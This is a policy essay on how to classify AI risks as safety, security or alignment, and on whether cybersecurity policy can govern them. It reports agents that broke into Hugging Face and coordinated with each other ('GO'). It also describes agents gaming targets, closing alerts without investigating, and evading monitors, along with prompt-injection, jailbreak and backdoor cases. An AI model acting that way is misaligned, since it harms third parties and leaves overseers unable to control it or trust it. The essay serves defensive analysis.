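The criminal means harm, so this is a security matter under the intent test. Under the target test, it is both a security matter, because he broke the chatbot's safeguard, and a safety matter, because the hospital suffers the consequences. The intent test is useful because the developer needs to prepare for someone who will come back with a better story. The target test also draws attention to the hospital, which can fix the weakness that the code exploits. A developer that saw only a robustness problem might block the thriller story but leave the criminal's account open, while one that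 saw only malicious use might ban him without fixing the safeguard.

Qi and colleagues defend the safeguard as part of the system, and also argue that studying jailbreaks now prepares developers for models whose answers will be more dangerous. The critics who doubted that jailbreaks matter were thinking of useless advice on bomb-making, an example that applies poorly to attack code. A criminal can run the code, see it fail and ask for a correction, which is hard to do with a bomb. A model has also already taken over a whole simulated company network, so it is difficult to argue that a jailbroken model would be useless to a hacker.

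Qi and colleagues also reject the opposite conclusion that some people draw from jailbreaks, that safeguards are worthless. They recommend judging safeguards separately for honest users and for attackers. Suppose a model without safeguards gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of ordinary conversations, and safeguards cut this to 0.1%. The safeguards would prevent 95% of the accidental harm, even if a determined attacker got past them nine times in ten.

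The two tests give conflicting results when someone jailbreaks a model for fun. Nobody means harm, so it isn't a security matter by intent, but it is by target because a safeguard has failed. The target test is the better guide here, since the developer usually can't tell whether the person means harm, and the safeguard needs the same repair either way.

#### A prompt injection that turns an agent against its user

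A nurse asks an AI assistant to summarise her email. One message contains hidden instructions to send this week's patient list to an outside address, and the assistant follows them.

Under both tests, the attack is first a security failure, because somebody meant harm and the assistant was compromised before any patient was hurt. Under the target test, it also becomes a safety failure when the patients lose their privacy.

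It is harder to say whether this is also a failure of alignment. An aligned system pursues what its users intend, and this one dropped the nurse's task for a stranger's. Lin and colleagues describe an overly trusting model as having a safety flaw that attackers can exploit. On that view, the developer should train the assistant to recognise whose instructions to follow. If the problem is instead treated as an attack, the hospital should assume that some injections will succeed and block the assistant from sending patient lists to strangers.

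The order of events favours robustness as the main label, because without the hidden text the assistant would have summarised the email. Defences that rely on a model's judgement have a poor record, which also supports this label and suggests limiting permissions first and treating better training as an extra.

#### A deliberately planted backdoor

If an outsider poisons the training data of the hospital robot's model, this is a security problem by both tests, because the developer is also a victim and the remedy is to check where the data came from.

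Now suppose that the developer planted the backdoor itself. Under the intent test, this is still a security risk. But Qi and colleagues describe security as protection against malicious *external* actors, and no outsider has touched this model. Under the target test, it is a safety risk, because the system harms the world around it. The closest of the three areas is malicious use by the developer. The model works as its developer designed it, so it is aligned with the developer but dangerously misaligned with the hospital. Calling a system "aligned" therefore means little without specifying with whom.

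The hospital cannot rely on the developer's own checks in this case and would need independent tests. Because tests without the trigger are likely to find nothing, it would also need limits on what the robot can do.

Someone can also trigger a backdoor by accident. If the trigger is a green dot and the hospital's printer supplier starts putting green dots on its labels, the robot will misbehave even though nobody chose the moment or the patient. Whoever planted the backdoor meant harm but the supplier didn't, so applying the intent test requires first deciding which act to judge.

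#### An agent that attacks a third party without instruction

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody at OpenAI intended them to. The incident was a safety failure whether classified by intent, because OpenAI didn't mean it to happen, or by target, because the AI systems did the harm. Both classifications imply that OpenAI should focus on how it trains, scores and contains its agents.

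From Hugging Face's perspective, this was a security incident from the beginning, because an intruder was using working credentials to move through its systems and the company's own confidentiality was at stake. It had to respond before it knew who was responsible. A victim can't wait for an answer to the intent test, and waiting wouldn't help much, because it has to shut out the intruder and replace the credentials whatever the intent.

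The case also weakens the main reason for sorting risks by intent, which is that accidents and attacks need different defences. An agent rewarded for getting a message past the checksum in Lin and colleagues' example could compute a new checksum as easily as the eavesdropper could. Engineers therefore need worst-case defences against such an agent, even if neither it nor anyone else is malicious.

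#### A careless user

A nurse pastes the notes of 40 patients into a public chatbot and asks for a handover summary. The summary is accurate, but the notes are now on the servers of a company that has no agreement with the hospital.

This is a safety problem under the intent test, because the nurse meant well. The target test gives a less clear result. Nobody compromised the chatbot, but the hospital's records are no longer confidential, and its security staff would probably treat this as a data breach.

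None of the three areas fits well. The model was reliable, nobody attacked it, and the user had no malicious purpose. The case is classed under reliability only because that area covers every harm without an attacker, and a more reliable chatbot wouldn't have helped. The useful remedies are an approved tool that keeps the notes inside the hospital, a filter that detects patient numbers, and staff training. If the label "safety" leads the hospital to complain to the chatbot's developer, the hospital will miss all three remedies.

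Sometimes both the user and the system are at fault. Suppose a clerk tells an agent to delete "old records", and it deletes those of patients who are due back next month. The clerk's instruction was vague, but the agent could have asked what "old" meant.

### Three other classifications

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues divide malicious use into criminal content such as scams, manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and include lost jobs and weaker human judgement. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

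This scheme is easy to explain to policymakers, and it includes harms that involve neither a faulty system nor a malicious user. But it has no category for attacks on AI systems. Bengio and colleagues discuss making models more robust in their chapter on managing risk, so the cases of the poisoned model and the hijacked assistant have no obvious place among the risks. The case of the careless nurse has no obvious place either, because the 2026 edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits privacy, which the 2025 edition covered.

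The attack on Hugging Face is clearly a malfunction, but it fits neither kind well. It was much more than unreliability. Yet Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and people regained control after some days. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. The July attack doesn't refute that, but it suggests that their definition leaves out a good deal of serious trouble.

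#### Who, whether on purpose, and when

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, took a different approach. The repository is a database kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and by its March 2026 version it held 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. The researchers ask three causal questions about each risk:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause it?
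- Intent: was it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: did it occur before or after deployment?

Each risk gets exactly one answer per question, which can be "other" if the risk is unclear or mixed. A separate scheme sorts the risks by subject into seven domains, such as privacy and misuse, and a risk can belong to several of them.

These simple questions are often hard to answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal (fooling a scorer), and breaking in was an expected part of the plan, so the risk looks intentional. But OpenAI was also pursuing a goal (testing its models), and it didn't expect the outcome. It is unclear from the definition of intent whose goal counts. Timing is also hard to classify, because most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

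Slattery and colleagues coded the cause of 21% of risks as "other" rather than human or AI. They acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems acting together, which neither category describes well. They also haven't tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way. Their other figures (42% of risks caused by AI and 38% by humans, 35% intentional and 35% unintentional) reflect what people have written about, not how often harm occurs.

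Slattery and colleagues classify only 13% of the risks as arising before deployment and 62% as arising afterwards, and they warn that this focus on deployed systems could hide threats from development. The 13% figure looks more important since July, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a developer's internal tests.

#### Inside the system and outside it

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), from the research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI, separates effects inside an information system from effects on people. It describes effects inside the system using confidentiality, integrity, availability and six other properties, including accuracy, safety and controllability. For effects on people, it lists 36 kinds of harm to four groups: consumers, people who don't use the AI system, society, and the companies that provide the system.

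The map's best feature is that it connects the two sides. For example, a prompt injection compromises a language model's integrity, its operators lose control of the output, the attacker has it write disinformation, and people who have never used the model believe something false. Defenders could intervene at any of these links. Kato and colleagues found that compromised integrity leads to more of the other failures than anything else inside the system does.

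They also distinguish compromising a property from abusing it. An attacker compromises a model's accuracy by making it give wrong answers, while a criminal who uses the model to write malicious software abuses its accuracy, which must be intact for the software to work. The same distinction separates robustness from malicious use, but the map allows one incident to count as both.

The map doesn't show how likely or severe any of the harms are, and Kato and colleagues leave the security of agents for later work.

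None of the three schemes includes exactly these five cases, so the placements below apply its definitions to them.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Kato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for attack code | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment | Compromised integrity, then abuse of accuracy and availability |
| Prompt injection against the user | No clear place | Human, intentional, after deployment | Compromised integrity and confidentiality, harm to consumers |
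| Planted backdoor | No clear place | Human, intentional, before deployment (or "other", since the harm comes later) | Compromised integrity or availability |
| Uninstructed attack on a third party | Malfunction | AI, intent and timing open to dispute | No settled place, since agents are not yet mapped |
| Careless user | Outside the 2026 edition's scope | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Harm to consumers' privacy with no attack on the system |

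A jailbreak and a prompt injection get the same answers to the causal questions, although the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. That difference determines whether a developer should restrict the user or protect them. The map separates the two, which makes it the most useful of the three classifications for planning defences, at least for systems that don't act by themselves. The broad headings of Bengio and colleagues are probably enough for a government deciding which problems to study.

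### Does each risk need exactly one label?

Many people who draw up classifications want the categories to be exclusive. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Failures, attacks and misuse have different causes.
2. Different causes call for different expertise.
3. Someone with the right expertise must be responsible for each risk.
4. If a risk has two labels, two teams can each leave it to the other.
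5. So each risk needs exactly one label, chosen by its cause.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Qi and colleagues observe that safety work deals directly with the harm AI may do to society and often draws on social research, while security work requires people to think like attackers and protect a particular system. Funders have also separated the two. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded defences against adversarial attacks.

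The best practical argument for separate categories comes from auditors. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* grew out of audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, and divides 70 specific risks into 10 categories. The auditors split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. Attacks require threat modelling and accidental failures require quality assurance, so they are in separate categories. This rule makes it clear whom to send when auditors plan their tests.

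The taxonomy's main example doesn't fit neatly into one area. It follows one risk, the leaking of personal data, through a published test of an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and then tried to extract them. When they made no special effort, the model disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials. The rate rose to 51% after they showed it one example of a model disclosing such data, and to 84% after three examples.

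Quality assurance would produce a figure like the 0%, while the 84% comes from thinking like an attacker. Both belong to the same risk, which Eticas files under privacy. The auditors can do this because they separate a risk from the mechanisms through which it appears and test each mechanism in its own way. That is sensible, but it means that each discipline applies to a mechanism and not to a whole risk, so a single risk may need several disciplines. Eticas also has a category for agents, which it defines by the type of system and not by the cause of harm, so an attack on an agent's memory could reasonably go there or under security.

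The argument's last step is its weakest, because premises 3 and 4 show only that each risk needs one owner, and a risk with one owner can still have several causes. For example, a hospital can put its security team in charge of forged labels and still record that forgeries succeed partly because the robot accepts labels too readily.

#### When one incident has several causes

Suppose a hospital records 100 incidents, of which 60 involved an attacker, 70 involved excessive permissions, and 30 involved both. If staff may choose only one label per incident and choose the attacker whenever both apply, they will attribute 40 incidents to permissions instead of 70. The hospital may then spend its money on catching attackers when narrower permissions would have prevented more harm.

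Fixes can also affect more than one area. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which fixing one problem creates another. If the security team makes the robot reject every label with unexpected text, it will reject forgeries, but it will also reject a label on which a pharmacist has written "take with food", and a patient may miss a dose. A team responsible only for attacks has no reason to measure how often that happens.

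Exclusive labels can also result in neither of two institutions addressing a risk. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these include security. Policymakers who use the term more narrowly then write rules that unintentionally leave security out. Nuclear power has long had separate treaties and laws for safety and security, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

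#### Sorting by remedy

If labels are meant to get the right people to fix a problem, it might be simpler to classify risks by their fix and ignore their cause. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a classification written for India, proposes roughly this. It counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A malicious deepfake counts, even though a user made it on purpose, because better safeguards might have stopped it. A failure caused by the physical destruction of a data centre doesn't count.

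The rule is easy to apply, and it stops developers from blaming everything on bad users. But it puts nearly every risk in the same category, because a new version could conceivably help in all five cases. Even in the nurse's case, a chatbot could warn people who paste in medical notes. Conceivable help is too loose a test. No new version could refuse the opioid thief's ordinary questions and still answer the same questions from a nurse unless it knew who was asking.

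Aggarwal and colleagues also exclude the deliberate use of autonomous weapons in war, because such weapons perform exactly as designed. But by their own rule this use should count, because a new version of the weapon could make it less harmful. Their exclusion makes the classification depend on intent again, though now on the designer's intent.

#### Several labels per incident

The alternative is to give an incident several labels, each describing a different aspect of it. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses this method to diagnose what went wrong in a record of an agent's actions. It labels each incident with the source of the risk, the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and the real-world harm. According to the paper, many lists of risks mix these up, for example by presenting "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as alternatives when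 one is a source and the other is what the agent then did.

The assistant that sent out the patient list would get the source label "indirect prompt injection", the failure mode "unauthorised information disclosure" and the harm "privacy harm". Nobody has to decide whether this was a safety or a security problem. With only 29 labels (eight sources, 11 failure modes and ten harms), the scheme can describe up to 880 combinations, though many of these would never occur.

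The scheme handles two of the five cases badly. The researchers mention innocent user error as a cause of harm, but their list of sources has no entry for it, so the clerk's vagueness would not be recorded. A planted backdoor would have to be classified as an internal failure of the agent, which leaves out the person who planted it. Adding two more sources would fix both problems without changing the rest of the scheme. This is harder with exclusive categories, because a new category usually takes cases from the old ones.

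Giving a risk several labels has drawbacks. If two people agree on each of three labels 90% of the time, independently for each label, they will agree on all three only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Totals also become harder to interpret, because the same incident is counted in several of them. And each risk still needs a named owner who responds when an incident happens.

Classifying risks and incidents separately resolves much of the disagreement. Before an incident, the hospital has to assign responsibility for each risk, and putting each risk in one category is a reasonable way to do that. After an incident, it needs to learn what went wrong, and a single category leaves out contributing causes. The security team can be responsible for forged labels, and the report on a patient who swallowed the wrong pills can still list the forgery, the robot's failure to detect it and the missed wristband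 check.

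## Placing the three areas under cybersecurity policy

Governments already have rules, agencies and emergency teams for protecting computers, and AI systems run on computers. This suggests an argument for treating AI risks as a branch of cybersecurity:

1. AI systems are software.
2. Cybersecurity already has standards, disclosure channels and incident teams for software.
3. These tools work on AI risks.
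4. Using them costs less than building new ones.
5. So AI risks belong under cybersecurity policy.

The institutions already exist. In May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). A new office for AI risks would take years to build such connections.

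AI systems are also software. The hospital robot's model depends on passwords, code libraries and a network, like any other program. But no programmer wrote its behaviour line by line, so nobody can stop it from skipping wristband checks by deleting a line of code.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments from organisations that advised NIST on AI agents. They emphasised such differences, noting that agents reason unpredictably, act with someone else's authority, remember what they have read and take many steps at machine speed. Several nevertheless proposed ordinary security engineering as the remedy. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers) all want at least one control outside the model that enforces fixed rules. Some of these companies sell security products, but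 the experiments in which adaptive attacks broke most published defences support their advice.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise. The tools save money only if they work, and how well they work varies considerably across the three areas.

### Reporting and repairing weaknesses

Suppose a security tester finds that the robot's label scanner crashes when a barcode is too long. She reports this privately to the manufacturer, which reproduces the crash, adds a length check that prevents it, and sends every hospital an update. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue of known flaws, so hospitals can check whether they have installed the fix.

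Now suppose she finds a pattern of dots that makes the model read "Ward 3" as "Ward 8". The manufacturer can retrain the model on dotted labels, which might cut the failure rate for this pattern from 90% to 2%. But a slightly different pattern may still cause the same error. Checking the repair is also harder, since she needs about 150 trials without a misreading to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%.

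Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) recommended starting from existing cybersecurity processes to deal with AI weaknesses, though they recognised that these weaknesses often can't be patched like coding errors. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. They advised organisations to include AI weaknesses when they manage their usual security risks, and urged researchers and security teams to experiment with extending the existing processes to cover them.

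This was sensible advice. An attacker will use whichever part of a system is weakest, and a hospital that handles model flaws separately from network flaws may miss an attack that combines them. A process can also be useful when it doesn't fully fix a flaw. For example, if the manufacturer warns hospitals about the dots, the hospitals can put a keyed code on each label while the manufacturer works on the model.

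Musser and colleagues also noted that AI weaknesses can resemble algorithmic bias more than ordinary software flaws. Both are statistical tendencies that a model learns in training, and retraining may reduce them without removing them. They recommended that people who study attacks on AI consult people who study bias. Disclosure channels don't normally provide for this kind of consultation.

Since then, companies and governments have run something like the proposed experiments. In June 2025 Microsoft gave a CVE number to EchoLeak, a prompt injection against its Copilot assistant that Aim Security had reported. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could read the email, follow its hidden instructions and leak company data. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

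EchoLeak fitted the process well because it was a specific route through a specific product. A developer can close such a route, for example by blocking the channel through which the data leaves, even if the model would still follow hidden instructions. The process works less well for a weakness in the model itself. Giving each of the contest's 8,648 successful injections its own number would make the list useless, since many may repeat one trick in different words. A single entry for the general weakness, that language models follow instructions hidden in data, would be accurate, but nobody could ever mark it as fixed.

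Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a wider system for general-purpose AI. It would include standard reports for "flaws", a broader term than security vulnerabilities, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and better ways of passing a report to every developer it concerns. Reports may need to reach several developers because an attack on one model often works on others, whereas a tester who finds that a long barcode makes a device fail has only one manufacturer to notify.

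CISA ran its first exercise for AI incidents in 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise dealt with threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability serious enough to disrupt an AI system's behaviour and require intervention. The definition that Raunak and Cihon quote from a later playbook doesn't require disruption. This is an improvement, because someone can recover patients' records from a model without changing its behaviour.

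### When the AI system has no flaw

A disclosure channel does not help against the employee who uses the robot's model to plan an opioid theft, because there is no flaw to report. The model is meant to tell staff when the drug cabinet gets restocked, and removing that function would also take it away from the pharmacist.

Cybersecurity policy includes tools that don't depend on finding a flaw in the AI system. Companies can share the technical traces of an attack, and possible victims can install updates and require a second proof of identity at login. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. Cybersecurity policy is therefore well suited to addressing malicious use when the harm passes through a computer network.

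One attack may still need two reports, one from the AI provider and one from the victim. Among harms that AI systems cause, Raunak and Cihon list a state running hacking operations through many accounts with an AI provider. This is misuse for the provider, since nobody has compromised its model, but an ordinary cybersecurity incident for each company the state breaks into. Investigators need both reports because the provider knows which accounts sent the requests and the victims know what the intruder did on their networks.

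The argument fails for most physical misuse. A cybersecurity agency has no particular skill in screening orders for dangerous DNA, tracing drone parts or guarding a drug cabinet. It could help investigate how a criminal used a model to plan an attack, but other agencies would have to prevent the attack.

Alignment failures raise a different difficulty, because there may be no attacker. At a security conference in 2026, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicted that internal breaches of company policy would cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, with malicious attacks causing the rest. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports his forecast. The forecast doesn't isolate alignment failures, because the 80% includes employees who share too much information or use AI in ways their company forbids, as well as AI systems that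 misbehave.

Some security controls work regardless of motive. If a hospital robot's medicine package stays locked until a scanner confirms the patient's wristband, neither the robot nor a thief can skip the check. But the robot might still meet its hourly target by serving the nearest wards first and leaving the distant ones until evening, without breaking a lock or exceeding its permissions. A security team can limit what the robot can do, but it has no special knowledge of which patients should get their medicine first.

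The same gap exists for reliability. Security staff already deal with some accidents, such as a server failure that stops the robot. They are less likely to notice that the robot has started confusing two similar drug names, because the network is working and every login is legitimate.

### What the standards cover

#### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that divides an organisation's security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies these functions to AI in three focus areas.

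| Focus area | What it covers | Hospital example | Closest of the three areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Cybersecurity problems that arise when an organisation adopts AI | Protecting the robot's model and data from tampering | Robustness against attacks |
| Defend | Using AI to improve cyber defence, and the difficulties of doing so | An agent that sorts security alerts | None, since this is a use of AI |
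| Thwart | Resilience against cyberattacks that use AI | Preparing staff for faked voice calls | Malicious use, if the attack is digital |

NIST acknowledges that the focus areas overlap. An agent that sorts security alerts belongs under Defend, but it also needs protection under Secure. The attackers who hid instructions in a company's web traffic exploited this overlap to get its security agents to stop recording.

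None of the three focus areas is about alignment, though the draft could address it at two points. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives an example from the draft's govern function, which recommends that the relevant teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI and be able to assess its decisions and respond to its errors. At the hospital, such a team might notice that the distant wards get their medicine late. But the recommendation doesn't give the team a way to decide whether the system's target was right.

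Alignment could also fall under Defend, because a defensive agent can pursue the wrong aim. Suppose a company scores its agent on how few alerts are still open at the end of the day. The agent could score well by closing alerts without investigating them. An attacker would benefit from this without having caused it, and a security team would have good reason to treat it as part of its job.

NIST mainly treats alignment as outside cybersecurity policy. Megas and colleagues don't want the profile to replace existing frameworks. They point out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers the responsible use of AI broadly and refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for cybersecurity risks. This division is reasonable, but NIST's labels don't always follow it. *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (NIST, 2026) lists the AI Risk Management Framework under "cybersecurity-focused work on AI",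 even though the framework deals with risks to individuals and society as well as to organisations.

The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) reports that NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which are more detailed lists of security measures for organisations that use AI. Even a final profile would be voluntary for most organisations. Goodwin Procter adds that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow such guides as more secure, so the profile may have some influence without legal force.

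#### The UK, Europe and China

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary and contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data and model. Under the code, developers should, among other things, protect their training data, test for attacks and publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. When developers can't supply an update, they should have a way to alert customers and other developers. This suits weaknesses like the dotted label, which hospitals need to know about long before a complete fix is available.

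The code is meant for security, but parts of it also help with accidents. Under the code, operators should study their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by changes in the data rather than by an attack, and systems should be designed so that people can oversee them. A hospital that followed the code might well discover that its robot was skipping wristband checks, but nothing in the code would lead the hospital to ask whether the robot should have an hourly target.

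ETSI, a European standards body, used the British code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then developed the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and differs mainly in its standing. National standards bodies vote on a European Standard, and a Spanish hospital can cite it in a contract with a German supplier more easily than it could a British government document. Like the code, the standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the EU's AI Act or Cyber Resilience Act.

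The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress added AI to China's binding Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research and the construction of computing and data infrastructure. It will also improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and *anquan* supervision. Zhao complains that *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The ambiguity may be convenient here because the same phrase can cover both a forged label and a robot that skips checks.

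Article 20 of China's cybersecurity law states what the government will support. It looks like the clearest case of a government putting all three areas under cybersecurity, but it doesn't define an AI incident, specify what developers should test or set a penalty for an unsafe model. The British code is voluntary, yet it is much more useful to an engineer. Article 20 shows that a cybersecurity law can mention ethics and safety, but it provides little evidence that cybersecurity tools can deal with them.

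### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices deal with control incidents, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and can define the task or keep people in charge. National Law Review reports a related term, "near-miss", for an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

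This definition of a control incident includes cases that others leave out, because the incident doesn't have to come near a catastrophe. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), by contrast, reserves "loss of control" for failures of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies as a control incident, and the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May would have been at least a near-miss.

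A control incident is narrower than an alignment failure. The practices are mainly for training and testing, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. At the hospital, a robot that skips the wristband check breaks a limit on how it may do its job, so this would probably count as a control incident if the consequences were significant. Neglecting distant wards wouldn't count, however badly it served the patients there, because it breaks no such limit. Misreading a smudged label probably wouldn't count either, because the robot makes a mistake without getting round any control.

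#### Why prompt injection doesn't count

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source told the agent to take it. Actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor therefore count as instructed. According to National Law Review, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

This exclusion is practical because an agent that follows a hidden instruction has had its integrity compromised, which the existing definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers. The investigations also differ. After an injection, the operator looks for the attacker's text and for other agents that have read it. After a control incident, the operator looks at how the model learned to exceed its limits and whether copies of the model might do the same.

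However, responders often won't know which kind of incident they have until they read the logs. The victim may never find out, and suffers the same harm either way. The security vendor's co-founder who criticised the practices in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for this reason. He is right about the victim, but the practices still leave injections to the ordinary rules for cybersecurity incidents.

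Groups of agents are harder to classify. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO". If the second agent counts as an adversarial source, the first acted on instructions and its action falls outside the definition. The words "one or more" agents suggest a better reading, that the group as a whole acted without instructions because no person told any of them to attack. This reading works when all the agents have the same operator. It is less clear how to classify a case in which one company's agent persuades another company's agent to break its limits.

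#### The five phases

The practices follow an incident through five phases.

| Phase | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit each agent's access, assess the risk before a run starts, and plan how to stop the agents |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its surrounding software, the computers and the network, and test the monitors |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
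| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Warn affected parties, meet legal duties, and share lessons with the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Most of these practices would be familiar to a security team. The agencies based them on the Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's existing guide to incident response, and one basic rule, to give a program only the access it needs, is decades old. The practices are therefore good evidence that cybersecurity tools can help contain an agent when no outsider has attacked it.

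They also show how much the tools have to change. Security teams usually try to keep intruders out, but here the operator starts the agent and must expect it to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. One suggested precaution is a canary, a decoy that an agent could reach only by leaving its permitted area, so that any contact with it raises an alarm. The agent may also attack its monitors, many of which are AI models that read its outputs, so the practices include treating those outputs as possible attacks.

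Investigators should also have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack would have met this standard only partly, because it relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack.

Recovery changes the most because, unlike an infected server, a model in training might learn from the response to an incident. If a developer penalises the model whenever a monitor catches it breaking out, the model may learn either to stay within its limits or to avoid the monitor. The practices therefore call for "training-safe recovery", meaning procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. Choosing such a procedure requires knowledge of how models learn, which an ordinary incident team is unlikely to have.

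The practices have a narrow audience. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's explanation that they deal particularly with unreleased advanced agents, which may have reduced safeguards. The co-founder in TechRadar counts about 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

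He also notes that the monitoring practice leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. The owners of those systems log this activity but often keep the logs for only 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, so an organisation keeping logs for 90 days would have had six days left before it began to lose the relevant ones.

### One incident guide or two

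*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of NIST's incident response guide, Special Publication 800-61. It covers cybersecurity incidents, and NIST now plans to adapt it for AI. According to MeriTalk, NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May 2026 workshop and sets out the next steps, describes a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm.

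This division follows the target test. Part A would give the hospital guidance on poisoned training data or a hijacked assistant. Part B would apply to a criminal who uses a public chatbot to write attack code, and to a robot that skips wristband checks. If NIST writes both parts, its main guide to cybersecurity incidents will cover all three areas, including failures with no attacker and no breach.

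The workshop's more than 400 participants found that existing procedures have trouble even with Part A, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes several of the difficulties. Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to many services, so responders also have to revoke the agent's permissions. The records they need may belong to a model developer or a cloud company, and the hospital's contract may not let it see them. Keeping every prompt and output would help investigators, but these can contain patients' details.

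An AI incident can also be hard to reproduce. If an agent fails in one run out of 200, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing the failure (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). As a partial solution, the October practices suggest replaying the recorded actions to check whether the improved controls would catch them. This tests the controls but doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

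According to Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, another reason to change the procedures is that frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately address systems that act for reasons nobody can observe and are hard to control when they behave abnormally. If responders can't tell how far a problem extends, they may shut down far more than they need to. A hospital that doesn't know why one robot delivered the wrong pills might stop all 20, delaying medicines that the other 19 could have delivered safely. The institute proposes judging systems partly by how well people can observe and contain them.

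There is a strong case for covering attacks and malfunctions in a single guide. When a hospital's dispensing robot gives six patients the wrong medicine, staff don't know at first whether someone forged the labels, the robot misread them or it skipped a check. In each case, they should spend the first hour on much the same tasks, stopping the robot, warning the wards and preserving the records. If separate guides assigned attacks and malfunctions to different teams, staff would have to identify the cause before calling for help.

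After the first hour, the cases require different work. Security staff can trace a forged label, but if the delivery target caused the problem, the hospital needs the people who set the target and the engineers who trained the model. A criminal's misuse of a chatbot requires other steps, such as closing an account and perhaps calling the police, so Part B would itself have to cover two quite different kinds of work. A shared emergency procedure followed by separate investigations would suit these cases better than making the security team responsible throughout.

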